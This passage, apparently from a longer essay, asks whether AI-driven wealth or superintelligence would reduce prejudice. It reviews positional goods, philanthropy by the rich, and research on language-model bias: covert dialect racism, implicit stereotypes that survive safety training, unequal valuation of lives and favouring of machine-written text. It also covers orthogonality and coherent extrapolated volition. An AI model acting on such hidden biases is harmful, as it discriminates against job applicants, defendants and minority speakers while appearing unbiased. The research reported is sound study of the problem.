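Civil wars begin more often in poor countries. Fearon and David Laitin confirmed this in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), but they interpreted low income mainly as a sign of a weak government that rebels could hope to beat. If they are right, some of the peace in rich countries comes from the police and the army rather than from contentment. An AI that gave every citizen a large income but did not strengthen a weak government might prevent fewer wars than the correlation suggests.

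Assadi also warns that people's current tendency to lose interest in additional wealth may change, and that abundance may be temporary. If the wealth that can be extracted from a fixed stock of resources is limited, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that rank becomes more important as societies get richer. Factories can make enough shoes for everyone, but not everyone can have the best house in town or a job in charge of other people. Hirsch called such houses and jobs positional goods. If more people get degrees, employers can ask for higher ones, and everyone has studied longer for the same jobs. He expected that once people had enough material goods, they would spend more of their money and effort competing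 for positional ones.

For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked respondents to choose between two societies with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. Even more people cared about rank when asked about attractiveness, but few would have accepted less holiday time in order to have more than others.

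Researchers elsewhere have found much the same pattern. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) reported that students in Costa Rica cared both about how much they consumed and about how that compared with what others consumed. The comparison mattered more for cars and houses than for holidays and insurance. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that people in a representative Swedish sample, on average, cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure and car safety compared.

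These answers are about imaginary societies, and people might choose differently if they really had to give up $50,000. Some may have chosen the first society for the practical reason that the highest earners can outbid everyone else for the best houses. Even taken at face value, though, the answers give reason for optimism about some goods. AI could give everybody long holidays and safe cars, and most people would enjoy these without comparing them to what their neighbours had.

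The surveys compare individuals, but Blumer's theory describes prejudice as a sense of group position. Suppose that Martin's group earns 60 on average and the minority in his town earns 40. If growth multiplies both by ten, to 600 and 400, his group keeps its lead and he may feel no different about the minority. If AI instead gives everyone 1,000, his group gains more but loses its lead. If Blumer is right, Martin may then resent the minority more than he did when he was poor, and may prefer the smaller gain that kept his group ahead.

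One reply is that people can compete on many scales. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that envy would do less damage in a society with no common ranking of what matters, since one person could be proud of his chess and another of her garden. A rich society with plenty of leisure would have more clubs, crafts and games in which to excel. This could help a good deal with individual status, but it would help less if two groups cared about the same thing, such as which language the schools use or who governs the town. Political power over a place is positional too, so an AI could not give both groups a majority on the council.

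### Whether the very rich become generous

Wealth might also reduce conflict by making people more generous. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect that after AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society develops could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and the selfish ones are usually satisfied sooner. Someone with nine houses gains little from a tenth, but saving a thousandth child from malaria does as much good as saving the first. On this argument, even someone who cares only slightly about others would, once rich enough, spend nearly everything on them.

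To make this precise, suppose a woman gets utility ln(c) from spending c million dollars a year on herself and 1 from each million she gives away. An extra million spent on herself adds about 1/c, so she should stop when c reaches 1 and give away the rest. With an income of half a million dollars she gives nothing, and with 100 million she gives 99 percent. If she cared a hundred times less about others, she would give nothing until her income passed 100 million, but with an income of 100 billion she would still give away 99.9 percent.

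MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They think that if people deliberately decide how to use vast resources, most of those resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied. But those wants need not be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. People may also want positional goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If the rival wanted the same, no amount of growth could satisfy them both, because each would need more than the other.

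Forethought also looks at how the rich behave now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent annual return, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or around 6 percent of that income. Among people in general, wealth correlates very little with the proportion given to charity, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic, especially if technology also gives them new ways to spend money on themselves.

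The 6 percent is a rough figure, and it would be higher if the real return were lower than assumed. Billionaires may also plan to give more later or in their wills, and much of their wealth is in shares of companies they want to keep control of. But their wish to keep control supports the doubt, because it is another desire that money does not satisfy. In the model above, a woman with an income of $50 million, about what $1 billion would earn at 5 percent, would give away 98 percent of it. Real billionaires either care much less about others than she does or have selfish wants that are much harder to satisfy.

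MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another way altruism could become more influential. Altruists have a reason to save and invest their money, because they can help more people later. If other people spend theirs sooner, altruists will own a growing share of the world's wealth. However, fanatics can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before the altruists' share has grown much.

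People may also want things for a cause rather than for themselves, and these ideological wants can be as hard to satisfy as altruistic ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument applies to prejudice too, though they do not discuss it here. Suppose two men each inherit a billion dollars. One mildly wants to help refugees, and the other mildly wants to keep them out of his country. While they were poor, both spent their wages on rent and food and had no money left to act on these wishes. Their wishes are no stronger now, but once they have all the houses and holidays they could want, the first man can pay for schools for refugees and the second can fund a political movement to close the border.

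## Language models that learned human prejudice

An AI could also be prejudiced itself. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which contains stereotypes. Researchers have tested whether models pick up these stereotypes and whether more capable models still have them.

### How a model learns a stereotype

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. Suppose that in the training text, the sentence "The nurse said that … was tired" continues with "she" nine times out of ten. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, the usual penalty for bad predictions averages

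−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q is 0.9. An even-handed guess of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the model away from it. The formula does not include the true share of women among nurses. If people write about nurses in a stereotyped way, the model that best predicts their writing will reproduce the stereotype, and a more capable model will reproduce it more exactly.

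In a second stage, human raters compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the ones the raters prefer. Answers that insult an ethnic group get bad ratings, so the model soon gives far fewer of them. But raters can correct only the prejudice they notice in the answers they see.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) studied what GloVe, a program far simpler than a chatbot, learns from text alone. Programs of this kind place each word at a point in a 300-dimensional space, so that words with similar meanings lie close together (Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*). The Implicit Association Test times people as they pair words. The researchers adapted it to GloVe by measuring how close the words were in this space instead.

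Collins reports in *Artificial Intelligence Will Be as Biased and Prejudiced as Its Human Creators* that GloVe, which had processed 840 billion words from the internet, placed Amy and Joan nearer to words like "home" and "parents", and John and Paul nearer to "corporation" and "salary". It also placed white-sounding names closer to "joy" and African American ones closer to "agony". No programmer had put these associations in. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that many of the same patterns occur in children's books and television, so children may learn them much as GloVe did.

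Some of the associations were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects. Others were accurate, such as GloVe's associations between occupations and gender, which reflected who held those jobs. More knowledge would not remove an accurate association. An employer's AI could still use it to make guesses about an individual applicant, which would be statistical discrimination.

### Open and hidden prejudice

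The second stage of training works well on open prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for prejudice that this training might miss. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy". They showed the texts to 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. Using questions that never mentioned race, they measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They got similar results with unpaired tweets.

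Psychologists asked Americans in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 to choose adjectives for Black people, and the answers became more favourable over time. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were closest to those from 1933, and even more negative. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, most models gave more favourable adjectives than people had in any survey.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, an earlier version of the paper, lists the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly to the group. The table compares GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was.

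| Question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks openly about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Shows only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

GPT-3.5's open adjectives scored 1.05 for favourability on a scale from −2 to 2, significantly higher than GPT-3's. Its hidden adjectives scored −1.03, compared with −1.15 for GPT-3, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger models were better at processing the dialect and showed less open prejudice, but they showed more hidden prejudice.

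Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to developers knowing to look for open racism but not for prejudice about dialect. Open racism is easy to recognise, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters mark it down. The common collections of rated answers contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. The paper describes the racism as obscured, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that GPT-3.5 had an opinion and hid it. Training changed the model's answers to direct questions about race but left its judgements of speakers based on dialect largely unchanged.

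The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of the dialect and 62.1 percent of other defendants. They sentenced 27.7 percent of murderers who spoke the dialect to death, compared with 22.8 percent of other murderers. No court would try anyone on the evidence of a tweet alone, so these figures don't predict real verdicts. But some companies already use software to analyse job applicants' social media posts, which is similar enough to be worrying. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

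### Models that pass the obvious tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 passed the standard tests. When a question did not contain enough information to tell which of two people had done something bad, GPT-4 answered that it could not tell 98 percent of the time. But when told to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

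Bai and colleagues score such answers by adding the shares of each group's words that fit the stereotype, then subtracting 1. If Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Random answers score about 0. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source Llama family with more than 33,000 prompts, and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The bias did not always favour the majority, since the models associated gay people with positive words.

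GPT-4's perfect score on "black" and "white" probably exaggerates its racial bias. Both words also name colours, and English speakers talk of black moods without thinking of race. When Bai and colleagues used African and Arab names instead, the bias was weaker but did not disappear.

They also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. Across all eight models, decisions were less biased than word associations, but bias in word associations did not always predict bias in decisions. For example, the word test showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names, yet GPT-4 tended to steer applicants with those names towards lower-status jobs.

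Larger models had stronger stereotyped associations, while bias in their decisions was unrelated to size. A medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found the same pattern with a similar word test. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and ChatGPT-4o 0.45, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. The study suggests that more capable models learn society's stereotypes more deeply. The small models' lower scores could also partly reflect incompetence, because a model that is bad at following instructions will pair many words at random, and random pairs score 0.

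*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little open stereotyping but a good deal of hidden stereotyping in somewhat later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1. Developers have since released much stronger systems, so the results in this section do not show how prejudiced the strongest models of October 2026 are.

### How models value lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether language models' choices between many pairs of outcomes fit a single scale of value. More capable models made more coherent choices, but coherent values can still be unfair. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

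That ratio is less alarming than it looks, because it also depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model choosing between saving one Japanese person and one American picks the Japanese person 61 percent of the time, odds of about 1.6 to 1. If doubling the number of Americans doubles the odds in their favour, 1.6 Americans balance one Japanese person. If doubling their number improves the odds by only 15 percent, it takes about ten Americans. A ratio of ten to one could therefore come from a mild preference in a model whose choices barely depend on how many people are at stake.

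A forced choice also produces an apparent preference even where there is none. A person who thinks all lives are equal would want to answer "neither" or toss a coin, but a model that has to name one option may be swayed by the wording or the order. Consistent choices across many pairs are some evidence against pure noise, but they do not show that the model would act on the ratio if it had to allocate real ambulances. Even so, the result should discourage developers who hoped that a more capable model would automatically value everyone equally.

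### Knowing that a stereotype is false

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements like "women are bad at managing people". But when Bai and colleagues asked it to assign a young married couple to lead two workshops, it tended to give Ben the one on management and Julia the one on weddings. People can also reject a stereotype and still follow it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's stated attitudes correlate only weakly with their implicit biases, which may reflect patterns in their surroundings more than personal animosity.

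One remedy is to make the model check its answers. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do this, it largely failed to detect the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) had more success by asking ChatGPT whether it could be wrong. The chatbot immediately identified the bias in its own word associations, so it evidently had the relevant information, but this had not affected its first answer. However, the question strongly hints that there is a mistake, so the result doesn't show that a model would find one unprompted.

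*Inference-Time Reasoning* found that letting a model reason before it answers also reduces implicit bias, but only in some cases. This is more encouraging for optimists than the results on model size, because a model with the right information may use it if it has time to reason, and later systems can reason for much longer. But the study appeared in February 2026, before the release of today's strongest models, so it can't have tested them.

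GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time instead of making it compare two. It answered yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science. An employer could therefore reduce discrimination by asking about each candidate separately, without retraining the model.

Removing every stereotype from a model's memory might be a mistake because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. An editor has to know what an ethnic slur means to keep it out of a newspaper. A superintelligence trained on our books would know that the stereotypes in them were false, and could also predict what a bigot would write next. Whether it was prejudiced in practice would depend on how it used both kinds of knowledge.

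### Favouring one's own group without human data

Models also learn a general preference for "us" over "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had received only the first stage of training favoured their own group and disparaged others. Some models that had also received the second stage did the same. Human writing is full of such sentences, so one might hope that an AI trained without any human writing would not have this preference.

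A simulation from Cardiff University and MIT gives a reason to doubt that superintelligent AI would end prejudice. For *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) programmed 100 simple agents and divided them into five populations. In each round, one agent could give up a small benefit to provide another with a larger one. The recipient might never return the favor, but giving improved the donor's reputation, and refusing without a good excuse damaged it.

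Each agent also had a level of prejudice, the fraction by which it discounted outsiders' reputations. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 3 helps only those whose reputation is at least as good as its own. Without prejudice, it would help an outsider with a reputation of 4. If it discounts outsiders' reputations by half, it counts the 4 as a 2 and refuses, and its own group accepts the refusal as justified. After every 5,000 rounds, some agents copied the strategies of others, usually agents that had earned more, and strategies occasionally changed at random.

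All the agents began with no prejudice. Within 10,000 generations, high levels of prejudice had emerged, and agents dealt mostly with their own groups, where they cooperated well. Refusing outsiders saved an agent from giving to those who might never give back. Once enough agents did this, the unprejudiced ones were exploited, and prejudice spread further. This left agents worse off overall, because they missed out on gifts from other groups. Better information would not have corrected the prejudice, since each agent was responding sensibly to the prejudice of the rest.

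The researchers' assumptions produced much of their result. They gave agents the option to discount outsiders but no option to favour them, so the first random changes could only increase prejudice. They also assumed that an agent's own group would excuse a prejudiced refusal. Prejudice fell when agents copied successful strategies from the whole population instead of only from their own group.

The World Economic Forum's *How AI can develop its own biases* overstated the study by presenting it as evidence that AI can now become prejudiced by itself and speculating about "anti-human bias". The agents were short lists of rules and had nothing in common with a chatbot. The simulation supports the idea that prejudice needs very little intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a great deal of intelligence would remove it. Clever agents in the same situation might see that they were all losing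 out and agree to stop, or they might just get better at identifying outsiders.

There is some evidence that language models are biased against humans. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between items such as products and academic papers, with one description written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. This may only reflect a preference for a familiar style, rather than favoritism toward other machines. Either way, somebody who wrote her own job application could lose the job to an applicant who had used a chatbot.

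### Whether a much more intelligent machine would outgrow it

The tested models are far from superintelligent, so an optimist can still hope that a much better reasoner would examine what it had learned and reject the prejudice. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the most careful argument for this. He begins with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a superintelligence that would destroy us. Even this goal is hard to specify, because it is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

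If Hume is right, it seems impossible for a machine to learn that one final goal is better than another, because it would need a standard to judge by, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard can be how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they "really" want. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think he has improved, not just changed.

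Goals also have to be coherent over time, since a plan fails if the agent's future self abandons it. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and its descendants, so it has to consider their goals too. Petersen extends the argument back to the goals of the people who designed the machine, and from them to everyone else's. He thinks a machine that tries to make all these goals coherent is more or less reasoning ethically. It would conclude that people wanted paperclips for holding paper, and so would not turn people into paperclips.

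The backward step looks weakest to me. A machine has a practical reason to care whether its successors share its goals, because they will carry those goals out, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Similarly, evolution shaped our desires so that we would have children, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

Petersen expects a superintelligent machine to treat conflicts among people as it treats conflicts among its own goals. Even if he is right, some of the goals it must combine are hateful, and coherence alone doesn't determine which side gives way. If most people in a country wanted a minority gone, expelling the minority might be the tidiest solution. The results in *Utility Engineering* are also a problem for his argument, since the more capable models had more coherent values but did not value lives equally.

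Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent. His argument has roughly six steps, and if each were 82 percent likely given the ones before it, all six would hold about 30 percent of the time. He also makes an exception for a machine whose goal is simple enough to program exactly. Developers might still make a superintelligence ethical on purpose, so the other 70 percent is not the probability of a prejudiced machine.

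In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question how people use the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal. The usual argument that AI threatens humanity combines this thesis with the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape our control. Müller and Cannon think the two claims rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The thesis is plausible if intelligence is only skill at achieving given goals. But a machine that outdid us at everything would need general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject them.

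Such a machine could consider whether its dislike of some group was justified, but the philosophers who imagined a consistent Caligula argued that reflection doesn't guarantee a particular answer. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with skill but no capacity for reflection could still do great harm. Their objection weakens one argument for expecting disaster but gives little reason to expect kindness.

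*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on an internet forum, makes the far stronger claim that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, and that any machine able to improve itself would therefore recognise objective value and protect humanity. Its evidence is that nature, engineers and computers repeatedly arrive at the same good designs, such as hexagonal cells, which enclose a given area with less wall than squares do. The essay gives the saving as 15 percent, but it is about 7 percent.

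The larger problem is that a hexagon is best only for someone who wants to use less wall, and a prison architect might want that as much as a bee does. The essay asserts that a mind that detects this kind of efficiency must also detect what is ethical. It also cites language models, which it says respond to elegance and to "adorable" animals without explicit training. But the models learned those responses from human writing, from which they also learned to associate a Black dialect with laziness. That prejudice should count as evidence against their wisdom if the other responses count as evidence for it.

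Armstrong defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis by asking what its opponents must believe. Anyone who denies that a capable machine could have a particular goal must believe that a society could not build such a machine, even with a million years, huge resources, and a powerful being threatening to destroy it if it failed. They must also believe that no well-resourced society could effectively pursue the goal itself. For prejudice, that last claim looks false, because the government of South Africa was capable of planning and kept the country's Black majority from power for decades.

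Armstrong also argues that if people can build an AI as intelligent as a human, they could give it any goal that some human has had. He lists scientists who ranged from humanitarian to vindictive, and others who did real evil. One of them is Philipp Lenard, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics and campaigned against "Jewish physics" under the Nazis. By this argument, an AI as intelligent as Lenard could also share his antisemitism.

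Examples from human history can't show how an agent far more intelligent than humans would behave, so Armstrong relies on theoretical designs that pursue whatever goal they are given. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions to maximise a reward signal. It would need unlimited computing power, but its design doesn't favour any reward over another. Its owner could reward it for keeping a minority poor or for curing malaria, and it would pursue either goal equally efficiently.

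## What an AI should do with prejudiced wishes

A developer who did not want to impose his own values on a powerful AI could tell it to give people what they want. But some people want to harm others or keep them away. Suppose Martin's town has 100 inhabitants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority, and an AI decides for them whether the minority may stay. Each member of the majority would gain 1 if the minority had to leave, and each member of the minority would lose 5. If the AI adds up these gains and losses, the total favors exclusion by 90 − 50 = 40. A vote would also favor exclusion, by 90 to 10. Many economists doubt that anyone can compare one person's gain with another's loss, but an AI that serves a whole town must somehow weigh the inhabitants' wishes against each other.

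### Leaving hostile wishes out

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi proposed that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but only after two corrections. The first replaces a person's actual preferences with well-informed ones, much as Richard Brandt's therapy was meant to do. The second leaves out antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi would not have needed the second correction if he had expected the first to remove all hostility. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, so a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality should not count. If the majority's gain comes entirely from hostility, the AI should count it as 0, and exclusion loses by 50.

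*Laundering preferences*, by the philosopher Robert Goodin (2010), explains why people propose filters of this kind. A theory that measures only how far people get what they want cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving man from the benefit of indulging his sadism. Laundering removes the objectionable preferences before anyone adds up the rest, whereas a bill of rights forbids certain outcomes whatever the total. Laundering therefore protects a minority only if the remaining preferences happen to favour it. Suppose that expelling the minority would give each member of the majority a gain of 0.4 from no longer seeing people he dislikes and 0.6 from buying their houses cheaply. Laundering would remove the first gain but keep the second, which is greedy but not hostile, so the total could still favour expulsion.

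| What the AI counts | Majority's gain | Minority's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wish | 90 | 50 | Exclusion wins by 40 |
| No hostile wishes, if the whole gain is hostile | 0 | 50 | Exclusion loses by 50 |
| No hostile wishes, if 0.6 of each gain comes from cheap houses | 54 | 50 | Exclusion wins by 4 |
| The same, if 2 of each minority member's loss is resentment | 54 | 30 | Exclusion wins by 24 |

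The last row follows from Harsanyi's list. People whose neighbours drive them out will resent it, and an AI that treats all resentment as antisocial will discount part of the victims' complaint. To avoid this, the AI would have to distinguish resentment of an injustice from plain ill will, which requires a view about what is unjust.

Somebody also has to decide which of the majority's wishes are antisocial, and the majority would have reason to disguise them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external preferences, meaning preferences about other people, as a separate problem. A man who likes the park better when nobody from the minority is there may truthfully say that he only wants a pleasant afternoon, but his pleasure depends on his dislike of the minority. A superintelligent AI might trace such wishes to their source much better than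 an official could. It would struggle more with a majority that sincerely believes the minority's customs offend God. These people think they are defending what is right, and they may consider it antisocial of the minority to want to stay.

The AI could avoid judging which wishes are hostile by ignoring every wish about other people's lives, kind or unkind. Some economists and philosophers favour this rule for a different reason. Without it, your friend's happiness counts once because she wants it and again because you do, so people with many friends count for more than people with none. But the rule would ignore the wishes of anyone in the majority who would be miserable if the minority were gone.

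### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, rejected filters that programmers choose in advance. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured in each other's company. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, a helpful friend would not just hand him box A. The AI should act only where the wishes it works out for people agree. Yudkowsky meant the proposal, usually shortened to CEV, as a first step that the AI would use to find out what kind of system people would want to replace it.

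In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up this justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. The AI concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes do not include killing Steve. Arbital's page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a milder case. A man who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and noticed how bitter he was towards people who wear them.

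In both cases, the person disapproves of his own hostility, or would if he noticed it. A man who is proud of his hatred gives the AI less reason to set it aside. Yudkowsky guessed that most people wish to be better, but called his own evidence for this worthless.

He also argued that hatred tends to cancel out when an AI combines many people's wishes. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India have opposing wishes, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This is a good point about two groups of similar size that hate each other, but in Martin's town 90 people are hostile to the same minority. If extrapolation removed some people's hostility and changed nothing else, exclusion would still win as long as more than 50 of the 90 stayed hostile. If those who lost their hostility also came to care about the minority, so that each counted exclusion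 as a loss of 1, it would win only if more than 70 stayed hostile.

Yudkowsky intended the AI to do more than add up people's preferences. He wrote that a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent, which is also the minority's share of the town. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to do something. Both rules would help the minority, but later in the paper he became less sure that the first version of the AI should contain them, because they might make that version too hard to improve. The AI would also consult all of humankind, so the opinions of one town would hardly matter. That would help a group disliked only by its neighbours, but it would do less for a group disliked almost everywhere.

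Any method of combining wishes has drawbacks that intelligence can't remove. Matthew Adler describes social choice theory as the study of which conditions on such a method can be met at the same time. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, proves that no method using only people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. An AI can avoid this result by also measuring how strongly people feel, as in the example, but then somebody must choose a scale for comparing one person's feelings with another's.

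Yudkowsky admitted that his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), could go badly. If only 20 percent of people were nice even after extrapolation, the other 80 percent might disenfranchise them. He still refused to tell the AI to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred. He argued that our judgement that compassion is better comes from human minds, so the AI will find it there if it is widespread. He expected that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into the AI himself, he would get at least three of them wrong. He also imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence. Neither he nor they would want the other to write in their own morality, so he looked for a rule that each could recommend to the other, and CEV was his best attempt. He allowed for a "Last Judge", a person who inspects the outcome beforehand and can stop the AI but not steer it.

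This is a strong argument against giving an AI a detailed moral code, but I find it less convincing against a short list of prohibitions, such as one on driving people from their homes. A mistaken prohibition would deny each member of the majority a gain of 1, and people could lift it later, but if it were mistakenly left out, ten people would lose their homes before the mistake was discovered. Yudkowsky would answer that whoever writes the list has taken power over everyone else. But a programmer who leaves the list out also makes a choice on behalf of the minority, who bear most of the risk.

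### Whether reflection would bring agreement

The minority would be safest if nearly everyone lost their hostility on reflection. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay that also discusses wealth and altruism, ask whether people with superintelligent help would come to agree about morality. They first give reasons to expect agreement. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. An AI could settle such disputes and point out errors of reasoning that people recognise once they see them.

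History also looks encouraging. Prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. AI might speed up this progress. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point.

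They doubt that this would produce agreement. People may agree about health and money only because both are useful whatever else one wants. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it hard to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also hardly begun to reflect, and their views could diverge as they continue. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart.

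MacAskill and Moorhouse are also cautious about past progress. People brought up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction, and they might have thought the same about authoritarian values if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop once AI does the work. Groups that suffered discrimination also won better treatment partly by organising and striking. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this because chickens and digital minds may be unable to do the same, but human minorities could lose this leverage too. In 1968, Black refuse collectors in Memphis won higher pay and union recognition by striking. The city could have ignored them much more easily if machines had collected the rubbish.

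The Forethought essay's central argument is meant to hold whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, the correct morality may be strange and demanding, and people may not want to follow it. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to learn it, much as they may avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Other philosophers hold that someone can accept a moral truth and remain unmoved, like a person who agrees that he ought to give but keeps his money. On that view, an AI could convince all 90 members of the majority that exclusion was wrong, and they might exclude people anyway.

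If there are no such truths, what is right for each person might depend on what they would want after ideal reflection. People would then have to reach the same views without any independent truth to guide them. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how far to depart from their present values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the preferences humans share are much too vague to settle all this. They therefore think it more likely that almost nobody would agree, or that humans, aliens and AIs would largely agree, than that humans would agree only with each other. If they are right, the hope that reflection would unite humans and the hope that a machine would outgrow prejudice by itself both depend largely on whether reflection leads very different minds to similar values.

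However, they ask whether people would agree closely enough to create almost the best possible future, down to which experiences are most valuable. Ending prejudice requires far less agreement, since two people can disagree completely about which experiences are most valuable and still both want the minority to stay. The variety of possible moral views is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism about the town than about the distant future. The argument about motivation applies better to the town, because people who profit from excluding others have an obvious reason not to listen.

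Some optimists expect people to agree on some moral questions even if there are no moral truths. Nearly everyone thinks needless suffering is bad and would prevent it if doing so were easy enough. People's opinions may also change with their practices. People who no longer eat meat have no need to defend factory farms, and employers who gained nothing by discriminating might stop believing the excuses for it. But people could still disagree about religion, nationalism and whether an ethnic group matters beyond its individual members, and these disagreements contribute to much of the hostility between groups.

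Another suggestion is that very rational people would treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence and defer to a survey of everybody's. They would then agree, but in Martin's town the survey would come out 90 to 10 for exclusion, and the minority would have to go along with it. Agreement can also spread for bad reasons. A creed whose followers must reject all others and convert outsiders may displace more tolerant creeds without being any truer.

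### Advisers who share one's beliefs

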